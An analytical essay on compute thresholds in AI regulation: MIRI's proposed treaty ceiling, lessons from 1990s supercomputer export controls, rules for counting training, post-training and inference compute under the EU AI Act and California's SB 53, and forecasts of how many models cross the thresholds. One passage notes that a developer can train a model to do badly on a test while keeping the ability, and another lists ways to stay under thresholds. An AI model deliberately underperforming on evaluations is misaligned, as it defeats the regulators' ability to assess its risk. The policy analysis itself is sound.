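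The treaty would also limit the chips anyone could keep outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, a run of unprecedented length that other countries might detect. But at the same speed, it would reach 10^22 in about a week. The chip limit therefore supports the ban much better than it supports the monitoring requirement.

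### Objections to MIRI's levels

In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader pointed out that the largest training runs had already used about 5 × 10^26 operations without causing a catastrophe, and argued that the treaty should therefore allow larger unmonitored clusters, of about 64 H100s. MIRI replied that the disagreement came mainly from its much lower ceiling on training.

The objection also applies to MIRI's ceiling. MIRI agrees that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, yet its ceiling is 500 times lower than the compute used to train the largest of them. Two years of progress at the rate MIRI cites would account for a factor of 9. The remaining factor of more than 50 has to come from faster progress or from doubts about whether existing models are safe, which MIRI has because tests may not reveal a model's full abilities. Someone who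 trusts the tests more, or puts a higher value on the models the treaty would forbid, could accept all of MIRI's reasoning about uncertainty and still choose a ceiling of 10^25.

Another reader warned that politicians might dismiss 10^24 because it is so far below the levels in existing laws, but suspected that legislators had chosen those levels for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI replied that it had focused on the safety analysis.

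A third objection was that regulators would probably never lower a threshold, so they should start well below the level that seems necessary given current algorithms. The draft treaty is meant to make lowering a threshold easy. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could block a permanent reduction.

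One reader also cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. If governments limit compute, developers have more reason to improve models in other ways, and compute becomes a worse guide to danger. MIRI's treaty would address this by restricting research on better algorithms. Its ceiling of 10^24 depends on those restrictions, so it would be much harder to defend in a law that limited only compute.

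Perhaps the most serious objection was that a safe threshold might be impossible to enforce. A reader thought 10^20 operations might be enough for superintelligence, and a single H100 could perform that many in about 27 hours. No government could prevent a computation that small, so the reader argued that planners should consider what they can enforce before they consider what would be safe.

### The limits on supercomputer exports

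American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The United States restricted exports of powerful computers to keep hostile countries from using them to develop weapons or break codes. By 1994 the special controls began at 1,500 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. Manufacturers complained that ordinary products kept exceeding the limit.

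Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, proposed a method for choosing a new limit. They started from three premises on which the controls depended:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require powerful computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
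3. Governments can effectively control the computers.

If the first two premises were false, there would be no reason for controls, and if the third were false, the controls wouldn't work.

The third premise gave them a lower bound, the performance of the most powerful computers that governments could no longer control. To judge which computers were beyond control, they considered the machines' size, the number sold, the sales channels, and how easily owners could upgrade them. They assumed that a machine became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale. The lower bound in mid-1995 was therefore 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and they expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A limit set below the lower bound would burden American companies without keeping computing power from anyone determined to get it.

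Goodman and colleagues used the first premise to set an upper bound. They asked people who worked on military applications for the smallest computer that could run each one. For example, a global weather forecast at 120-kilometre resolution could run on a workstation of about 200 Mtops, while a tactical forecast at 45-kilometre resolution needed more than 10,000 Mtops. Many applications fell below the lower bound, including the basic ones in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, and Goodman and colleagues considered these already lost. Above the lower bound, they found one group of important applications starting at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000.

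The limit therefore belonged between about 4,000 and 7,000 Mtops. A cautious government could choose the bottom of this range to control everything it could, while one that cared more about trade could choose the top, since few important applications lay in between. Goodman and colleagues also considered going above the upper bound if the extra sales were worth more than the few applications given up, which is the same trade-off as in the decision rule. Because both bounds were moving, they recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

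In January 1996 the government raised the limits. For a group of countries that included Russia and China, exporters now needed a licence for computers above 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and from 2,000 Mtops for buyers that raised military or proliferation concerns. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that the study had no empirical evidence that machines below its lower bound were uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with more powerful ones. Officials also could not explain the 2,000 Mtops figure, which was well below the level the study considered controllable.

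The Commerce Department defended the decision by citing rapid technological change, the wide availability of computers and the limited number of military applications that needed powerful ones, according to GAO's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). It also called GAO's focus on whether foreign companies sold such machines an outdated Cold War idea. GAO had found that Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The two sides were partly measuring different things, since GAO looked at who else sold the machines, while the study by Goodman and colleagues looked at whether American machines would reach restricted buyers despite export controls. Goodman and colleagues had admitted that controllability was partly subjective, so their numerical interval was less objective than it looks.

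Even so, the method had an advantage over MIRI's. Engineers could say how large a computer weather forecasting or sonar needed because they had already built such systems, whereas no one can yet say how large a training run a superintelligence needs.

### When no level works

Goodman and colleagues recognised that the interval might one day be empty. Computers whose export nobody could control might become powerful enough for every important military application, or people might learn to build powerful machines out of ordinary parts. In either case, no limit would satisfy all three premises, and the government would have to ask whether to have export controls at all.

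The interval narrowed quickly. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Its authors found it increasingly hard to name an application that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that export controls could seriously delay. The Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, noted when it announced the study that buyers could get new and used machines by mail order and link small computers together to solve large problems.

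By August 2000 the limit for countries such as Russia and China had risen to 28,000 Mtops. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already linked readily available computers into clusters of up to 70,000 Mtops. The controls applied to single machines, and each computer in a cluster fell below any plausible limit, so raising the limit to 70,000 would not have solved the problem. GAO judged the system ineffective. It recommended that experts look for other kinds of control and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures it needed against countries that had obtained the computing power. The controls may still have caused some delay, since officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

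For AI, the lower bound would be the largest training run someone could carry out undetected, and the upper bound would be the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model. Cheaper chips raise the lower bound, and better algorithms reduce the upper one. MIRI's treaty is partly meant to keep a gap between them by tracking chips and restricting research. The gap is small by the treaty's own figures, because a permitted cluster of 16 H100s could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

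If the bounds crossed, governments could not make any ceiling on training compute effective, however low a threshold the decision rule recommended. They would have to control something else, such as research or the use of models, or prepare defences against models they could not prevent. A reporting requirement could remain useful for longer, because a government can still learn about the developers who comply even if others evade it. Goodman and colleagues similarly thought that the lowest limit they considered might still serve as a trigger for examining individual sales more closely.

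## Which computation is essential to a model's performance, and which only enhances it?

Every compute threshold needs both a number and a rule for which computation counts toward it. Developers use computation to pre-train a model, to generate synthetic text for it to learn from, to train it further and to run it for users. A legislator who sets a threshold of 10^25 operations could count all of this, or only the part that contributes most to the model's capabilities.

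A removal test is one way to identify the essential computation. It takes away one input and checks whether the model can still reach a chosen level of performance, such as solving half the problems on a hard mathematics exam. The input is *essential* if the model cannot reach that level without it, and *enhancing* if the model can reach it anyway and the input only makes the model better, faster or cheaper.

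Whether a computation is essential depends on the level of performance chosen. Reinforcement learning may only enhance a model's ability to write a ten-line program, which the pre-trained model could already do, but be essential to finishing a project that takes a programmer a day.

Whether an input is essential also depends on what may replace it. A model without a calculator might do arithmetic just as well if its developer had pre-trained it with 20 times as much compute. The calculator would then only enhance performance if the developer could afford the extra training, and would otherwise be essential. For a law that classifies particular models, a more natural test is what the same model could do without the input, with nothing else changed.

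Testing whether an input is essential by removing it works badly when inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose a model can pass an exam with either more reinforcement learning or more time to think, but fails with neither. The model still passes when either one is removed, so both are classified as enhancing, and a regulator who counted only essential inputs would count neither.

### "Required" technology in export law

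American export law contains a related distinction. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which now runs the controls, restricts certain products and the technology "required" to make them. "Required" covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels".

In the Bureau's example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using technologies A, B and C can reach 399 MHz at most, but adding D and E takes the product to 400 MHz or above. Only D and E count as "required", although the manufacturer uses all five.

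Under the removal test, A, B and C would be essential too if the manufacturer can't make the product without them. The Bureau's definition instead covers whatever takes the product over the threshold. This suits export control, because A, B and C also go into unrestricted products, and restricting them would hinder ordinary trade.

Suppose a pre-trained model fails at some dangerous task but succeeds after reinforcement learning. Under the removal test, both stages of training are essential. By analogy with the export definition, only the reinforcement learning would count, which is the reverse of counting pre-training alone. The analogy is loose, since the Bureau wrote its definition for knowledge and software, not quantities of computation. But it illustrates that the stage that uses the most computation may not be the one that makes the model capable of the task.

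Export law can also restrict enhancements such as accessories, which make a product more useful but aren't needed for it to work. When the Bureau decides whether an altered product is a new development, it distinguishes improvements in reliability or cost from changes to "basic performance or capability".

### Applying the removal test

Most inputs to an AI model can fall on either side:

| Input | Enhancing when | Essential when |
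|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | rarely | the task needs language or general knowledge |
| Synthetic data (text that a model produced) | good human text is plentiful | good human text has run out |
| Fine-tuning | it makes an existing ability easier to use | it teaches something missing from pre-training |
| Reinforcement learning | the model would succeed anyway, given enough attempts | the model would fail however often it tried |
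| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | it saves compute | the developer could not reach the level otherwise |
| Tools | a calculator speeds up arithmetic | the task needs today's news or a laboratory robot |
| Inference compute | a short answer would usually be right | the task takes many steps |

Pre-training is the only computation that is essential for nearly every task, which gives some support to counting it alone toward a compute threshold. But a threshold based only on pre-training can still miss most of what makes a model capable.

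### What enhancement is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure enhancements in units of training compute. They defined the *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one.
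4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer's developers taught the 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the gain from tool use was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

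| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use several tools | more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
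| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training it to follow instructions | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | unchanged |

The measure fits the removal test. If a gain is finite, a developer with enough money could have reached the same performance by pre-training alone, so the technique only makes that performance cheaper. The technique is essential if no amount of pre-training would have been enough, in which case C′ doesn't exist.

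The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' published results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain from a technique. Each gain applies to particular tests, whereas extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. They also did not know how gains add up when developers combine techniques, or whether they grow with the size of the model. They were more confident in the overall finding that most techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

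This pattern limits what any rule for counting compute can do. Take a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations whose developer then teaches it to use tools. On the relevant tests it might match a model trained with 4 × 10^25, but its total rises only to 2.002 × 10^24, so including the extra operations makes no practical difference. A regulator worried about enhancements that take little compute has to lower the threshold or test the enhanced model.

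### Counting pre-training alone

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They accepted that enhancements could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but thought regulators should allow for this when they set the level. They argued that

- scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so nobody had an empirical basis for a threshold on the combined total
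- fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent apart from one small robotics model, so including it would barely change the total
- developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring and reporting each version would be a heavy burden

The argument about scaling laws has weakened a little. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing the model's score on a mathematics exam rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning. But the chart has no numbers on its compute axis, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the public data on this kind of scaling thin.

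The argument about size has weakened much more. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, builds its Composer models by training an existing open model further. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's disclosure that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than the base model's pre-training had taken. Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports a Cursor vice president's estimate that about a quarter of the total compute came from that base. Composer 2.5 has the same base, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* puts Cursor's own share of its compute at 85 per cent.

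Cursor is unusual because it got its base model without pre-training one and could spend its whole budget on later training. Later training was at first a small share of training compute at the largest companies. Epoch AI believes reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of OpenAI's training costs for o1 and o3. The Composer figures therefore show that later training can use more compute than pre-training, but not that it usually does.

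The shares may also be misleading if Cursor measured chip time rather than operations. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training reaches 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 per cent. If Cursor used three quarters of the chip time at half the efficiency, it would have performed 60 per cent of the operations.

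Even a small share of the compute can be essential. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush writes that lowering the pre-training loss improved the model's performance after reinforcement learning. Cursor's own training therefore built on the base model rather than replacing it.

### Counting later training too

European and Californian legislators chose the broader count. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to make a model more capable before releasing it, which includes fine-tuning and producing synthetic data as well as pre-training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

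The Commission's rule covers some computation that never changes a parameter. If a developer has a model generate 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the work of generating all 100, unless the data are public. This can matter a great deal. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six. If all the samples are the same length and the same model generates them and learns from them, then for each parameter and each token of a sample:

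generating 100 samples: 100 × 2 = 200 operations

training on 10 samples: 10 × 6 = 60 operations

The developer must count 260 operations, of which the usual formula, 6ND, would have captured only 60.

Developers may leave out the compute used for

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour
- failed experiments and research whose only product is human knowledge
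- training a larger model from which this one was distilled
- training auxiliary models, such as one that scores attempts during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

Some of these exclusions fail the removal test. A small model may owe most of its ability to a larger one, and reinforcement learning that relies on a scoring model can't proceed without it. The Commission says it excludes public data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A likely reason for excluding larger models used in distillation is that they would often exceed the threshold themselves and be regulated separately, but this wouldn't hold for a model its developer never puts on the market.

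The Commission also addresses the worry about repeated measurement by treating everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer keeps a running total of compute, even after release, so a model can cross the threshold years later through further training. A separate rule covers other companies that modify the model.

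California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data. It also does not require the "preceding foundation model" to be the developer's own, so a company that builds on someone else's model would apparently have to include that model's original training in its total.

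### One model, three totals

The same model can fall above or below 10^25 under these rules. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 30 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best third.

| Computation | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
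| Training on the best attempts | 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating all the attempts | 2 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

If only pre-training counts, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the model is 28 per cent below the EU's threshold. It is still below if the developer counts every operation that directly updates the parameters, as the Commission does for ordinary general-purpose models. The Commission's cumulative count for systemic risk also includes generating the attempts. That puts the model 20 per cent above the threshold, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. SB 53's method would probably give the same total, which is far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

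Depending on the counting rule, this model's total is either 7.2 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25. The second figure is 67 per cent higher, a difference much larger than the 30 per cent error the Commission permits in estimates.

### Models that other companies modify

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the "provider" of the modified model, and so responsible for it, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the stricter duties for such models.

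The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover a modest change to a large model but exclude a thorough reworking of a small one. The Commission does not derive the one-third fraction from evidence about how capabilities change. It admitted that few modifications met the criterion in 2025 and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

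Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1 per cent of the compute used to train the base model, far below the Commission's threshold of a third. Composer 2 is far above that threshold, because if Cursor contributed three quarters of the total compute, it used three times as much as the base model had taken, or nine times the threshold.

A modified model can also cross 10^25 when the original does not, because the Commission tells developers who build on an existing model to count the compute used to train it. By Cursor's figure, Composer 2 would exceed 10^25 if its base took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The base, Kimi K2.5, has about 32 billion active parameters, so training it on about 13 trillion tokens would take that many operations. Meta used more tokens than that for its 70-billion-parameter model. If Cursor's figure refers to chip time and Cursor's share of the operations was only 60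 per cent, the base would have needed about 21 trillion tokens for Composer 2 to reach the threshold. Composer 2 may well be above it either way.

The one-third rule has two weaknesses. First, a company that cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute must use a third of a legal threshold instead. If the original was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the company's threshold is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which is 90 times lower than the 3 × 10^24 that would apply if it had the information. Second, the rule applies to each modification separately. Three companies in a row could each add 30 per cent to the training compute of the model they received, more than doubling the original total, and on a literal reading none of them would become the model's provider.

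A compute test also can't detect modifications that use little compute but have large effects. Training Toolformer to use tools took about 0.1 per cent of the original compute. The Commission treats its criterion as indicative, so it could still hold the modifier responsible, but it would need evidence about the model's abilities.

### Inference compute

So far the computation in question has all taken place before anyone uses the model. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that the computation used afterwards could undermine training thresholds altogether. He cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. As a rule of thumb, he adds 0.7 powers of ten of pre-training for each power of ten of inference. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given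 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8

or nearly 10^27 operations, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds.

This wouldn't hold for every task, because inference compute helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. Many techniques also stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute. But Ord notes that developers were quickly raising that limit, and that OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

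A legislator could add inference compute to the total, but Ord objects that this would regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same model would be under the threshold for a customer who asks simple questions and over it for one who lets it work on a proof for a week. Its developer also could not know the total before release. Ord instead suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. Most leading models now have such training, so this would lower the threshold for them. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar view emerging among researchers, who would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add separate rules for inference.

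Developers can also use inference compute during training to build its gains into the model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. Its network estimated which moves were promising in a given position and who would win. A search program ran the network thousands of times to evaluate positions several moves ahead, which produced stronger play but took more computation. DeepMind had two copies of the system play 25,000 games against each other using this search, then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved network could then produce, without a search, moves that had previously required one, and DeepMind repeated the process with the new network.

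Search that only chooses moves in a match enhances performance in that match, but if the network learns from the results, the search improves every later game. A developer who trained a language model on search results would have to count the search compute under the Commission's rules, because the search produces private training data. The developer could leave it out under a rule that counts only pre-training.

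### Abilities that pre-training alone did not show

In a later post, to which Epoch AI replied, Ord also argues that inference is a much more efficient way to improve performance than reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on the mathematics exam from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, matching the improvement from inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

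Epoch AI agrees that inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because better training methods can make the slope much steeper. It also notes that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks it could not have done before "with any amount of test-time compute". Reinforcement learning is essential for those tasks by the removal test. Extra inference compute is essential too, because the training works largely by teaching the model to use longer reasoning well.

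It is difficult to establish that a pre-trained model lacks an ability altogether. Suppose it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to nine in ten. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^k

which is 63 per cent for 10,000 attempts and 99 per cent for about 46,000. If a computer can check the answers, as it can with a program that must pass certain tests, the ability was already within reach and reinforcement learning made it thousands of times cheaper. If nobody can pick out the right answer, 46,000 attempts are useless and the training has supplied something new.

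Falling prices also move the boundary. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 in inference today would cost $500 in two years, so many more people could afford to use an ability that only a rich company can afford now, without any further training of the model.

The distinction between essential and enhancing computation can therefore be drawn for a given task, budget and set of substitutes, but it can't be used to decide in advance which stages of training should count. Reinforcement learning can be essential, and two models with the same pre-training can differ greatly because of it. Convenience is the best remaining reason to count only pre-training, but it has become a weak one now that later training can use several times as much compute. Europe and California are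 right to include later training that developers do themselves, because it can use a lot of compute and developers can measure it.

Counting operations achieves little for tools, inference compute and fine-tuning that takes little compute, whether the test classifies them as essential or enhancing. Regulators can find out what these add by testing the model with them in place. Heim and Koessler leave post-training out of their count, but they want such tests to use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible.

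## How well do compute thresholds pick out the models that matter?

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds, giving six reasons to use training compute. It tracks risk, it is easy to measure, developers know it before training, outsiders can check it, developers can't easily reduce it without making a worse model, and it rises with the cost of development, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. They think no other measure does as well on all six.

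Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disagrees. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), draws on her essay.

### Does compute track risk?

Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters outperformed a growing number of bigger models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

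But a count of parameters is not a measure of compute. The Llama model learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon from only 3.5 trillion:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

Falcon therefore took about 5 times as much compute, not 22 times. Both models are far below 10^25, so no law would have treated them differently, but the example still shows that better data and methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute.

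Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds. MIRI estimates that each took roughly a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, yet both are clearly more capable than the original GPT-4. The EU's threshold would cover GPT-4 but not the other two, unless the Commission designated them individually.

Cohere also objects that capability is not the same as risk. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight, and aviation authorities use thresholds for obstacles near airports, because good evidence connects those measures to harm. Nobody has comparable evidence for compute. Hooker adds that the best-documented harms of scale, such as more toxic text and a greater tendency to memorise private data, appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

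Heim and Koessler would deal with such harms through rules that don't depend on compute. A law can regulate hiring software because it is used for hiring, and it can apply copyright and privacy rules to every general-purpose model. They reserve the compute threshold for large-scale harm to society. This division is reasonable in principle, but Cohere also worries that the threshold will draw scarce safety staff away from present harms, and having separate rules for those harms doesn't prevent that.

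Erben and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, report that compute weakly predicts a model's average performance across many tests but does not reliably predict its performance on any one task. Regulators worry mostly about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and compute is a poorer guide to these than to average performance.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to work as a first filter. Later tests can rule out harmless models that cross the threshold, but nobody has to run those tests on models below it, so small but dangerous models can be missed.

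The best answer to the concern that compute thresholds miss some dangerous models is that new dangers should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, observed that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Heim and Koessler also expected improvements after pre-training to help large models at least as much as small ones, which would keep the ranking the same. If so, a regulator who tested the largest models would learn about a dangerous ability before smaller models acquired it, but would not have a complete list of dangerous models.

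The pattern has since become less dependable. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls pre-training compute a "good example of how a proxy can go wrong", because reinforcement learning and inference compute now matter more than they did. The paper instead defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

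How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes compute as adequate for Biden's original purpose of getting a few known companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposes real costs. Heim and Koessler advise attaching light duties to crude measures. Biden's order fits that advice because it required only reports. The EU's AI Act fits it less well, but Heim and Koessler think codes of practice could make the Act's costlier precautions depend on test results.

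### Measuring compute early and checking it

Hooker complained in 2024 that the laws did not specify which operations to count, and Erben and colleagues found a year later that there was still no standard method for all kinds of model. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little while the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. At that rate, the 30 per cent error that the European Commission permits is worth

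ln 1.3 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.19 years

or a little over two months of growth. This is a fair point about where to set a threshold. It is no comfort to a developer whose model comes out just below 10^25 by one method and just above it by another, but the Commission's guidelines have since settled many of the questions Hooker raised.

Compute works better as an early measure. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main pre-training run begins. The regulator can't do much at that point because there is no model to test. They therefore recommend that the developer notify the regulator in stages: when it commits the compute, when training ends, and when the model is final.

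Checking from outside is the weakest of the six claims, at least in practice. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took at least 10^25 operations. For many of them the developer has published too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. To see how well this works, it applied the method to models whose compute was already known. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and two models that were really below the EU's threshold came out above it:

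| Model | Actual compute | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

A regulator with legal powers could do better. Erben and colleagues suggest that it require each developer to calculate compute from both the hardware and the model's size, and that it investigate when the two figures differ or when a model performs unusually well for its declared compute. Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, and employees could report violations, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud companies.

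*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers since August 2026. Fines give developers a reason to report honestly, but outsiders mostly don't check developers' compute, even though they could. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complained in November that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify their compute.

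### Evasion and the cost to small developers

A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is harder to manipulate, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a worse model.

The argument depends on the words "with given methods". *Beyond Training* lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to obtain a frontier model while staying below a compute threshold:

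- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding a trained model into a larger one
- using more inference compute than usual

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a developer can stay under the EU's compute threshold without breaking any rule by distilling a larger model into a smaller one, because the EU's count for the smaller model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

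Heim and Koessler distinguish evasion from ordinary progress in algorithms, which lowers compute use without any intent to escape regulation. The distinction helps regulators decide whom to punish, but it doesn't help them identify dangerous models, because a capable model below the threshold goes unexamined whatever its developer intended.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, makes the related objection that the AI Act began as a technologically neutral law, regulating systems by their use, and that a threshold on a single technical quantity departs significantly from this. A developer who gets the same ability from better data or more inference escapes duties that fall on a rival who used more training compute. A neutral rule would have to be based on the ability itself, which regulators can't measure before training.

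The last of the six reasons, that thresholds spare small developers, was true when legislators chose the numbers but becomes less so every year. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run of 10^25 operations, which they priced at about $7 million in 2024, will cost about $1 million in 2030:

$7 million ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 2.1) ≈ $1 million

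### How many models the thresholds catch

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models, from 12 developers, trained with at least 10^25 operations. It rated its estimates as precise for only 9 of them. It thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. Its estimates exceeded 10^26 for two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which it labelled speculative).

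*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how fast these numbers will grow. It projects the total compute developers will use for training each year, then divides that total among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

| Threshold | Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
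| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Each year adds more models than the year before. Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain governments and burden a growing number of developers.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different forecasting method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of runs, then assumes that other models will be spread out below it much as they were in the past. It forecasts about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between the last two figures would give about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval.

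Both forecasts assume that past trends in compute continue, so they are not fully independent. They are also sensitive to that assumption. Epoch AI expects 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep building at the largest scale, and 528 if investment booms. Even the low figure is about 30 times the number in mid-2025.

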